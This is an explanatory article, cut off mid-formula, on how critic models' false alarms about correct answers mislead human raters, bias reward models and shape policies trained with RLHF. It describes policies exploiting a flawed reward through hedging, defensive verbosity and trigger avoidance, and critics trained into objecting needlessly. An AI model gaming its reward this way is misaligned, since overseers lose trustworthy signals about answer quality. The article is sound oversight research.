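# How false-positive critiques distort preference labels and the policies trained on them

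## What is a false-positive critique, and how can it reach a trained model?

A false-positive critique, or false alarm, reports a serious flaw in a correct output. To train language models on human judgments, developers hire raters to score or compare a model's answers. Some developers also give the raters a critic, which is a second model that reads a task and an answer and describes the answer's supposed flaws. Critics help raters catch mistakes, but they also report mistakes that aren't there. When a rater believes such a report, a good answer enters the training data with a bad rating. A model trained on many of these ratings may learn the wrong thing.

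Here is a made-up case. The task asks for a Python function that returns the last n items of a list, where n is at least 1 and no larger than the length of the list. A model writes two answers. This is the first:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

It is correct. A negative index in Python counts back from the end, so the slice starts n items before the end and runs to the end. The critic nevertheless reports that the function crashes with an IndexError when n equals the length of the list. It doesn't (slicing a Python list never raises that error; the list [3, 5, 8] with n = 3 simply comes back whole). The second answer looks more careful:

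```python
def last_items(items, n):
    if not isinstance(items, list):
        return []
    result = []
    for i in range(len(items) - n, len(items)):
        try:
            result.append(items[i])
        except IndexError:
            pass
    return result
```

The second function also works on every input the task allows, but it is worse code. Its `try` block guards against an error that cannot occur on those inputs, and its type check is harmful. If a programmer passes a tuple by mistake, the function returns an empty list without warning, where the one-line version would have returned the right items. The critic flags none of this. A rater in a hurry picks the second function because the critic reported a crash only in the first.

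### From one comparison to a trained model

The rater's choice of one output over another is a preference label. These labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow users' requests. Then they collect raters' comparisons of outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a network that predicts how a rater would judge an output. Last, they optimise the policy, which is the model they want to improve. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward outputs that score well.

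The reward model's usual form, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, is short. The model r assigns a number to a prompt x together with an output y, and the chance that a rater prefers output y₁ to output y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting r until these chances match the labels, so the label from the example pulls the score of the slice down and the score of the loop up.

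Developers usually limit how far the policy can shift in pursuit of a higher score by adding a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies rarely run this pipeline only once, and that they keep updating the labels and the reward models. Much of the evidence on how wrong rewards affect a policy comes from a newer method related to RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rather than a rater checks the answer.

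### Why raters got critics

Human raters miss errors in model answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. The problem grows as models improve because, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the remaining mistakes are subtler. A policy rewarded by people who miss its errors can learn to write answers that look good but are wrong.

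Using AI to help people judge AI is an older idea. Three proposals from 2018, called iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, all rest on it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, turned it into a working critic at OpenAI. They relied on an assumption that sounds safe enough: confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out is easier than finding it. (In the example above it was very easy. The rater just didn't do it.)

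The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The researchers trained models to imitate critiques written by people, then asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight distinct model-written critiques of each summary and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws. They found 45% of the flaws that summary writers had planted, compared with 27% for labelers working alone. They also criticised 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

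It is hard to tell how much of that harshness the summaries deserved because, as Saunders and colleagues noted, a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a fair critique of a poor one. They asked the people who wrote the deliberately flawed summaries to judge the critiques, and these writers accepted 71% of those from assisted labelers and 73% of those from unassisted ones. But the assisted labelers wrote many more critiques. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per answer, and the same figures imply that invalid ones rose too, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. Because all of those summaries had a planted flaw, the check can't show how often labelers accept an invented flaw in an answer that has none.

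On the critique task, Saunders and colleagues forced the model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. Labelers found no flaw in over 30% of the outputs of the most capable models, compared with less than 15% for the weakest. So as the policy improves, a critic that must always produce a critique more often has to criticise an answer that is fine.

### Invented flaws, nitpicks and exaggerations

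A complaint can be unfair without being a false alarm. The IndexError is an invented flaw, because the code doesn't raise one. A complaint that the function lacks a docstring (a line describing what it does) would be true but trivial, because nobody asked for one. OpenAI calls such complaints "nitpicks", and they mislead only when the rater treats them as serious. If the task had asked for a docstring, leaving it out would be a real but small flaw, and a critic that labelled it critical would be overstating it. Running the code can show that the crash is invented, but it can't show how much a docstring matters.

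Some cases are borderline. With n = 0, the one-line function returns the whole list because −0 is 0. A critic that flags this describes Python accurately, but the task rules out n = 0, so the critique adds a requirement and is still a false positive when used as a reason to reject the function.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted 4,190 explanations that five language models gave for rejecting correct Python functions. Nearly half (48.2%) claimed that the logic was wrong or incomplete, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement, 13.2% claimed a boundary error that did not exist, and 11.7% misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of these rejections therefore cited flaws that did not exist. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports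 more varied causes, including misunderstood statements, missing context and too much concern with things other than correctness. In a few of its cases, the model was right to reject the code and the tests were too weak to show it. "Correct" in this literature usually means "passes the tests", so a small share of apparent false alarms correctly identify faulty code.

### Two vocabularies for one mistake

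In papers on critics, a "positive" is a reported flaw, while in papers on verifiers (the programs or models that check answers for reward), it is an accepted answer. A critic's false positive therefore leads to what the verifier papers call a false negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses the verifier's sense, in which a false positive rewards a wrong response. Jin and Chen also use a plainer pair of terms that avoid this confusion.

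| What happens to the output | The critic's error | Verifier papers' term | Plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but marked down or denied reward | False positive | False negative | False rejection |
| Flawed, but rewarded | False negative (a missed flaw) | False positive | False acceptance |

A false alarm and a false rejection are still separate events. The false alarm is something a critic writes. It causes a false rejection only if the rater goes along with it. (Gupta and Joshi also fold both error rates into one number, Youden's J, the share of correct outputs rewarded minus the share of flawed outputs rewarded.)

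### The four links

The imaginary IndexError can change a trained model only if four things happen in sequence: the critic reports it, the rater believes the critic, the reward model generalises from the resulting label, and the policy exploits what the reward model has learned.

**The critic errs.** There is plenty of evidence of this. Jin and Chen gave models a task description and a correct function and asked whether the code met the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model and the newest they tested, rejected between 26% and 62% of correct functions, depending on the benchmark and the prompt. Several models rejected more correct functions when asked for more than a verdict. On one benchmark, the older GPT-4o rejected 26% when it answered only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and supply a fix. These rates depend heavily on wording. In an earlier study, *Uncovering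 Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), GPT-4o rejected 48% on the same benchmark with a similar yes-or-no prompt. Neither study involved raters or trained a policy on the verdicts, so both cover only the critic's mistake.

A simple format check has some protection against false positives, because an output that fails it really did break the format. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a language model searching for errors has no such protection, but developers can filter its critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained their model to estimate whether an answer has any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. Developers could use low scores to withhold a critique from raters. Code allows a stronger filter. Jin and Chen ran the model's proposed fix and the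 original code on the same tests, and overturned the model's rejection of the original if both passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. Averaged over five models, false rejections on one benchmark fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though false acceptances rose slightly in some settings. This filter requires something to run, so it can't check critiques of a summary or a piece of advice.

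**The rater believes the false critique.** OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a critic's hallucinated problems. In a comparison, a false critique changes the label only if it changes which answer the rater prefers. Criticizing an answer the rater would have rejected anyway doesn't change the label.

Raters' accuracy can depend on which parts of a fact-checker's output they see. Jain and colleagues tested this with different groups of raters on the sentences where their fact-checker was least confident. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided raters, but those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did not. This second group still gained when the fact-checker was right (79.3% accuracy against 71.3% unaided). Majority votes also helped, raising unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% on the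 full set. The study used human raters, which is rare in this literature. But the fact-checker could pass false sentences as well as fault true ones, so the result shows misplaced trust in general rather than trust in false alarms specifically.

**The reward model generalises.** In the formula, r takes only the prompt and the output, not the critique, so the reward model cannot distinguish a loss caused by a false report from any other loss. It can only fit the output features that correlate with losing. Whether this does lasting harm depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to the output's features once its correctness is fixed, so no feature would predict them. Systematic errors depend on a feature, called a trigger. For example, if the critic tends to falsely report crashes when code contains a negative slice, and raters tend to agree, outputs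 with negative slices lose repeatedly and the reward model can learn to score them low. Enough sound labels on similar code would counteract this.

**The policy exploits it.** Gupta and Joshi note that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. For false alarms, the concern is avoidance, which the policy can learn only if it sometimes writes outputs without the trigger and earns more reward for them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that systematic errors can slow, stall or wreck training, depending on their type. Both works study automatic checkers, not human raters. The main restraint at this stage is the KL penalty, which Lambert's book treats as necessary because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Fresh labels might also help, but only if the critic behind them has improved, since otherwise the same false alarms recur in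 every round.

Nobody has traced a false-positive critique through human raters' labels to a trained model. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper behind OpenAI's code critic CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described the experiment that would come closest, but judged it too expensive. It would need a separate round of critic-assisted labelling and training for each balance between bugs caught and bugs invented. The evidence therefore comes from studies that each cover one or two steps of the process, often with a model or a program in place of the human rater.

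### What the policy might learn instead

If every link holds, training rewards the policy for writing answers that draw fewer complaints. The policy could avoid triggers, for instance by using loops instead of negative slices. It could hedge, qualifying its claims or making fewer of them so that a critic has less to attack. Or it could learn defensive verbosity, adding text or code to forestall criticism rather than because the task needs it, like the type check and the useless `try` block in the second function. Any of these could raise the reward whether or not the answers improved. Because critics also report real flaws, the policy could learn to write fewer bugs, as its developers hoped, and a single training run could teach it both this and the habits above.

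## How often does a critic's false alarm end up in the label?

How often a false alarm ends up in the label depends on how often the critic flags correct outputs and how often raters then accept the flag. Studies tend to measure only one of these rates, often on outputs that nobody has verified as correct. The way the two rates combine is less intuitive than it looks, so this section explains that before turning to the studies.

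### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs and 800 of them are correct. The critic flags 70% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the correct ones. Raters look into each flag, accept 90% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, and mark an output down only when they accept a flag against it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Correct outputs | Flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|
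| Written by the policy | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged by the critic | 160 | 140 |
| Marked down by the rater | 64 | 126 |

The critic is 3.5 times as likely to flag a flawed output as a correct one, but correct outputs outnumber flawed ones four to one, so 160 of its 300 flags (53%) are wrong. The raters reject more than half of these false flags, so only 8% of the correct outputs are labeled bad. Those 64 outputs still make up 34% of the 190 labeled bad.

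In general, let c be the share of outputs that are correct, f and h the shares of correct and flawed outputs that the critic flags, and a and b the shares of false and true flags that raters accept. Then

share of bad labels that are wrong = c·f·a / (c·f·a + (1 − c)·h·b).

Now let the policy improve until 95% of its outputs are correct, and leave the critic and the raters exactly as they were. A correct output still runs an 8% risk of a bad label. But 84% of the flags are now wrong, and so are 71% of the bad labels. (Youden's J doesn't register the change. It is 0.92 − 0.37 = 0.55 in both cases, because it ignores how common correct outputs are.)

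The newest model that Jin and Chen tested rejected at least 26% of correct functions on every benchmark and prompt, so the assumed 20% false-alarm rate is not pessimistic. The 40% rate at which raters accept false flags is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If raters accepted false flags as readily as true ones, 18% of correct outputs would get a bad label instead of 8%.

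### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model from 2024, is now outdated, but OpenAI described in unusual detail how it built the critic for its own raters. CriticGPT quotes passages from an answer and comments on each.

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues needed answers with known flaws. They paid contractors, from the same pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They also recorded whether each critique caught the inserted bug and whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem". The researchers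 trained CriticGPT on these rankings using RLHF.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the bug was ChatGPT's own mistake rather than a planted one, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported far more nitpicks and nonexistent bugs than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT did when prompted to act as a critic.

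One published CriticGPT sample contains both a correct comment and an overstated one. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a certain directory. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that comparing the beginnings of the two paths is insecure, since a directory with a name that starts the same way would pass. It also objected that the function opens files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT overstated such issues. A rater who has just confirmed the first comment has some reason to trust the second.

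Longer critiques caught more bugs and also invented more. The researchers used this to build a dial. Their search procedure makes the critic quote a passage, samples several ways to continue, keeps the best and repeats. From 28 candidate critiques it picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ gives longer critiques, which miss fewer real problems but include more false ones. McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which value of λ would produce the best labels.

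Contractors who wrote reviews with CriticGPT's help filtered out some of the bugs it invented. Their review form came already filled in with its comments. They often deleted these or left them unchanged, and less often reworded them or added their own. The finished reviews were about as thorough as the critic's, with fewer invented bugs than the critic produced alone but more than people produced alone. At a given level of thoroughness, the teams invented fewer bugs than the critic did, however the critic was tuned. The false alarms that got past the contractors were presumably the ones that were hard to check.

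These results don't give a value for f or a. Both test sets consisted of code with a known bug, so the invented bugs were extra complaints about answers that deserved a low score anyway. The results don't show how often CriticGPT invents a bug in correct code. The count of invented bugs also depends on the contractors' judgment. They agreed with one another much less about things like nitpicks than about whether a critique named the planted bug, and they would have counted a false alarm that fooled them as a real bug.

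In one experiment, the researchers did measure labels against the truth. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, only one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to bugs that the critic missed, so the result provides little evidence about false alarms, but it does show that a critic can do well on planted bugs without improving the labels.

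### The answers that were "flawless" until a critic read them

The most quoted evidence that critics improve labels comes from ChatGPT training data, most of which is not code. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When a critique reported a problem, reviewers looked at the answer again with the critique in front of them. In 24% of those cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave a similarly poor rating to only 6%.

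The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that the critic quadrupled the number of errors people caught, though it may have. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Suppose it flagged 25 out of every 100 answers, including all 6 that a second contractor would have marked down unaided. Then 6 of the 25 flagged answers, or 24%, would get a poor rating even if nobody read the critiques. I picked those numbers to fit, and no critic sorts answers that perfectly, but any critic that is better than chance at choosing what to flag will produce part of the gap this way.

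The rest of the gap could have two explanations. Either the first contractor missed a real error that the critique exposed, or the critique described an error that wasn't there and the reviewer believed it. In both cases, the data contain a low rating for an answer previously labeled "flawless". To tell the two apart, researchers would have to show the same flagged answers to a second group without the critiques, which removes the effect of selection, and then have experts check which of the reported flaws exist. For answers that aren't code, the expert check is slow and sometimes contentious.

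The reviewers judged the complaints for themselves. In the other 76% of flagged cases, they did not report a problem that substantially lowered the rating, either because they rejected the complaint or because they found it too small to matter.

Researchers still often collect human verdicts only on flagged cases because it saves a lot of work. *Counsel* (2026) is a dataset of human judgments on critiques that three model judges wrote about the work of AI agents, and its annotators reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error. You can use such data to estimate what share of flags are wrong (the 53% in the example), but not what share of correct runs get flagged (the 20%), because the data leave out correct runs that no judge flagged. *Counsel*'s annotators also saw each run to its end, while the judges had seen only the steps so far, so the annotators were better placed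 than an ordinary rater to spot a false alarm.

### Why critics report too much

A critic in use mostly reads correct answers, at least once the policy is good. But the large majority of CriticGPT's training data was code with deliberately inserted bugs, because contractors agreed less about critiques of unmodified code, and critics trained on unmodified code alone did much worse. A model that nearly always sees broken code gets little practice at reporting that nothing is wrong, though no experiment isolates how much this contributes to false alarms.

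The critic's reward also affects how many false alarms it raises. A contractor who ranks critiques of sabotaged code knows about one bug for certain and can see at once whether a critique names it. An invented bug lowers the critic's reward only if the contractor recognises it as invented. OpenAI's instructions did ask for accurate and concise critiques, and this led the trained critic, when used without the search procedure, to make fewer false claims than ChatGPT but also catch fewer bugs. The search procedure had the opposite effect. It raised a critique's score for every extra quoted passage and forced the critic to start by quoting something, which made it hard to reply that the answer was fine.

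Other developers reward a critic based on the revision that follows its critique. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Critique-RL*, using small models on school mathematics problems. One model answers, the critic comments, the first model revises its answer, and a check against the known solution scores both attempts. No human rater takes part. One of the rewards they tried gave the critic 1 when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and nothing when the revised answer was wrong. The critic became what they call "aggressive". It got more wrong answers fixed, but it did not learn to leave right answers alone.

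An example with invented probabilities and the paper's rewards shows why. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right and the critic approves it, the expected reward is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. If the critic objects instead, and the other model repairs half of its wrong answers and keeps 30% of its right ones, the expected reward is 0.25 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.17. Objecting has the higher expected reward even though the answer is probably right.

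Xi and colleagues also tried giving the critic a reward of 1 whenever the revised answer was right, regardless of the first answer. With the same probabilities, approval now has an expected reward of 0.75 and objection 0.35, and the critic they trained this way did object too rarely, protecting right answers but leaving wrong ones unfixed. Rewarding the improvement from the first answer to the second had the same result, which makes sense because the critic can't influence the first answer, so the same critiques still get the highest reward. Their remedy, which works where the right answers are known, was to reward the critic first for judging the original answer correctly, and only later for useful revisions as well.

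A critic can only benefit from needless objections if its partner gives in to them, and models do. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the model that receives criticism rather than the critic. Their feedback came from templates that challenged, queried or praised an answer without adding subject knowledge. Even so, the large model Qwen3-max fell from 51.16% to 48.84% accuracy on biology questions after such feedback, because it abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. Rewarding only the final answer can hide this, since corrections and new errors cancel out.

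*ReCrit* therefore scores the change itself: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for abandoning a right one, 0.6 for keeping a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. Abandoning a right answer costs 1.6 compared with keeping it. Under the reward that made the other team's critic aggressive, the same loss cost the critic 0.2. *ReCrit* also mixes hostile, neutral and friendly feedback, because a model that hears nothing but objections may simply learn to change its answer whenever somebody objects. (A critic that earns its reward by beating a generator has an even blunter incentive to object.)

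### Do people believe a wrong critique?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In experiments, people don't always defer, but they do so often enough to justify concern. Most of these experiments involve fact-checking or question answering, so they measure trust in every kind of wrong help, not only false alarms.

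*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an early experiment in which crowdworkers had to judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Half the claims were true. Some participants saw only the claim, and others also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. Accuracy was 87% when the explanation was right, compared with 61% without help, but only 35% when it was wrong, compared with 49% without help on the same claims. Participants spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, and often said that the explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic.

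These figures also show why it is hard to measure how often raters accept a false flag. With only two possible verdicts, 35% accuracy means that participants sided with the wrong explanation 65% of the time. But 51% would have reached that wrong verdict unaided, so the explanation can account for only about 14 points. The worked example avoids the problem by assuming that raters never mark anything down without a flag, though real raters do.

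Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study also compared how different forms of AI help affected accuracy when the AI was wrong. A bare verdict did not significantly reduce accuracy, but a verdict with either a confidence score or reasoning did. A critique is a verdict with reasoning, so it is closer to the harmful formats than to a bare verdict.

Warnings, bonuses and practice did little to protect raters from the AI's errors. The tutorial told raters that the AI made mistakes, and a warning appeared above its output. In a further test, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. By a later round of the study, the raters had more practice and were much more accurate unaided, but showing them the AI's full output, including its confidence, now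 lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

Showing people arguments for both verdicts reduces misplaced trust, but it can also lower accuracy. In the ChatGPT experiment, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the single explanation was wrong, and fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Jain and colleagues' version of this debate format neither misled nor helped raters.

Wrong help doesn't always lower raters' accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed lay raters GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a brief explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the estimated change was slightly positive but not significant, though some raters did use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut on tedious tasks. However,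 raters who see two rival answers know that one must be wrong, while raters who see a critique reporting a crash have no such reason to doubt it.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) is the study closest to a code critic at work. Its 29 participants reviewed small programs with planted faults, sometimes from scratch and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews listed 8.8 issues on average, and participants kept 7.1 of them, about 81%. When they started from GPT-4's review, participants wrote longer reviews than they did unaided but found no more of the planted faults (a median of half in both cases), and they tended to focus on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. The 81% counts real and false issues together. Raters in the worked example accept a smaller share of all flags, 63% (190 of 300).

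Acceptance also varies with the person and the form they fill in. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked AI-generated labels. When they had to supply a correction for every label they called wrong, they corrected fewer labels and let more errors stand. Annotators with a lower opinion of AI corrected more labels, including more that were already right, but were more accurate overall. So there is no single human value of a, and a developer who makes disagreeing more work will probably get more agreement, whether or not it is warranted.

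### Model judges that stop checking

When a model replaces the human rater as judge, researchers can read its reasoning to see whether it checked the critic's claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did this for five pairs of models on programming-contest problems and abstract visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline had no critic.

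In two of the five pairs, the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. For the smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both judges tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it, and a judge that does this can't catch a false alarm. Overall, though, their verdicts got neither better nor worse. In these two pairs the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain by listening to it.

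In the other three pairs, by contrast, the judges kept checking. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than they did without a critic, and rejected correct answers about as often. When these critics erred, they usually approved a wrong answer rather than inventing a flaw in a correct one. One likely reason is that Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, whereas Saunders and colleagues required theirs to find fault every time. Even the judges that kept checking scored within 3 points of the critic at telling right answers from wrong, so their labels were only about as good as the critic's own verdicts.

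## What does a reward model learn from correct answers marked down?

A reward model learns which output won each comparison, but not why it won. The usual formula linking its scores to raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Solving it for the difference between two outputs' rewards gives

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of comparisons that the first output wins. A believed false alarm turns a win into a loss, which lowers p and therefore the gap.

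### Random errors shrink the gaps

If an output's reward should be 2 higher than another's, careful raters would choose it 88% of the time. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, it wins 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 ≈ 80% of its comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.4. In general, flipping a share ε of the labels changes an output's win rate from p to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. As long as ε is below one half, an output that should win most of its comparisons still does, so the order stays the same. Large gaps shrink the most. With 10% of labels flipped, no output can win more than 90% of the time, so the reward model can't learn a gap above 2.2 however much better the output is.

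False alarms are more lopsided than random flips because they only count against correct outputs. Suppose they make each correct output lose 8% of the comparisons it would otherwise win, matching the rate of bad labels in the earlier worked example. Two equally correct outputs are affected equally, so the gap between them stays at zero. A correct output that should beat a flawed one 88% of the time now beats it 81% of the time. The order changes only where raters could barely tell the two apart. For example, a correct output that they would have chosen 54% of the time now wins just under half the time.

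Reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human ratings, after replacing some of the ratings with arbitrary ones. They then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original ratings, 75.7% when half were arbitrary and 53.2% when all were. (An arbitrary label points the right way about half the time by luck, so in the middle case only about a quarter of the labels were wrong.)

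Policies can also tolerate flipped labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a standard preference dataset and trained a small Qwen model on it with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, though the policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each output. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model beat the starting model in 62% of comparisons, and three human judges gave nearly the same figure.

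### Systematic errors become a penalty on a feature

The one-line Python function from earlier uses a negative slice. If the critic invents crashes only when it sees such a slice, these false reports might make the function lose 8% of its comparisons with equally good functions that don't have one. If the other 92% split evenly, the function wins 46% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.46/0.54) ≈ −0.16.

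The reward model usually doesn't see the critiques, so from the 8% of lost comparisons it learns to slightly mark down every function with a negative slice, including those the critic never flagged. If negative slices mostly occur in short functions, it may also learn to mark down short functions in general. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reward models favoured keywords or length regardless of quality, so this kind of shortcut is plausible.

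Only the difference in false-alarm rates matters here. If functions without the slice also lost 3% of their comparisons to false alarms, the gap would be −0.10 instead of −0.16. But the difference can be very large even when the average rate is modest. Suppose believed false alarms affect 8% of all correct outputs, all of them among the 10% that contain the trigger. Those outputs then lose 80% of their comparisons to false alarms alone. They win 10% overall, and the gap is −2.2.

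Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, analyse what happens when raters mark single outputs as good or bad and the error rate differs from one output to the next. They keep the rate at which good outputs get bad labels separate from the reverse, which suits false alarms because they only raise the former. If a correct output has a chance μ of getting a bad label, the expected training loss is

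(1 − μ) × (loss for the label "good") + μ × (loss for the label "bad").

Once μ passes one half, the wrong label carries more weight than the correct one, and the model learns that the output is bad. In the concentrated example, μ is 0.8 for outputs with the trigger. Pan and colleagues also note that noisy labels alone generally don't reveal these error rates, so correcting for them requires at least a few trusted labels.

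Real preference data seems to have uneven error rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noticeable inconsistency in public datasets, whether people or models supplied the labels, and more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. A penalty of this kind appears when the error depends on something that one output has and the other lacks. An error rate that depends only on the prompt doesn't create one, because both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the errors shrink the gap between them without favouring either.

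In one sense the reward model is accurate, because functions with negative slices do lose more often in its training data. This makes the problem hard to notice, since developers normally test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If the same raters labelled those comparisons with the same critic's help, a reward model that has learned the penalty will score better than one that hasn't.

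### When more data helps

With 100 comparisons between functions that have the slice and functions that don't, chance alone moves the win rate by about 5 percentage points, so a reward model can't reliably distinguish 46% from 50%. With 2,500 comparisons, chance moves it by about 1 point, and the reward model can distinguish the two. More data therefore makes the reward model learn the penalty more reliably.

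More data can remedy random flips. Im and Li (2025) proved this for DPO and related methods in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, using an idealised model of the data in which examples with opposite preferences form two clusters. If the clusters are well separated and the flip rate is far enough below 50%, the trained model makes almost no errors on new comparisons. The required gap between the flip rate and 50% is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so about four times as much data halves it. Poorly separated clusters need much more data, and at a flip rate of exactly 50% the labels carry no information.

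Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe the opposite case. They analyze DPO with a simplified policy that weighs each feature of an output separately. This policy can come to rely on a feature unrelated to quality, either because winners have more or less of it than losers on average or because it occurs alongside features that do matter. Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove this reliance, because both patterns are properties of the source. When false alarms are believed, they create the first pattern, because outputs with the trigger lose too often.

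Moya and colleagues also deliberately built such data and trained a small Llama model on it. In one task, the safe answer in each pair was always the preferred one. It usually contained more emojis than the other answer in training, but fewer in the test. To weaken the link, the researchers added "ties", pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen by coin toss. Even with 500 randomly selected ties, the model preferred the safe answer in only 59.3% of test pairs. Selecting the ties on which the model's implied rewards differed most raised this to 68.4%. In a similar task with hotel listings, the results were 74.6% with random ties and 92.1% with selected ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains that ties with random labels shrink the bias but can't remove it, because the original comparisons still contain it.

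Hiring more raters may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines a different source of bias, raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. In its illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, and adding raters only measures that bias more precisely. A critic is also a working condition that raters share, so if it makes the same convincing false claim to everyone, many raters will make the same mistake.

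### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

A gap of −0.16 looks harmless. It means that raters choose the function with the slice 46% of the time instead of 50%. But the policy's training doesn't stop at reproducing how often raters choose each kind of output. It pushes the policy toward whatever scores higher, and only the KL penalty holds it back. For a fixed reward model r and a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy is

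π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

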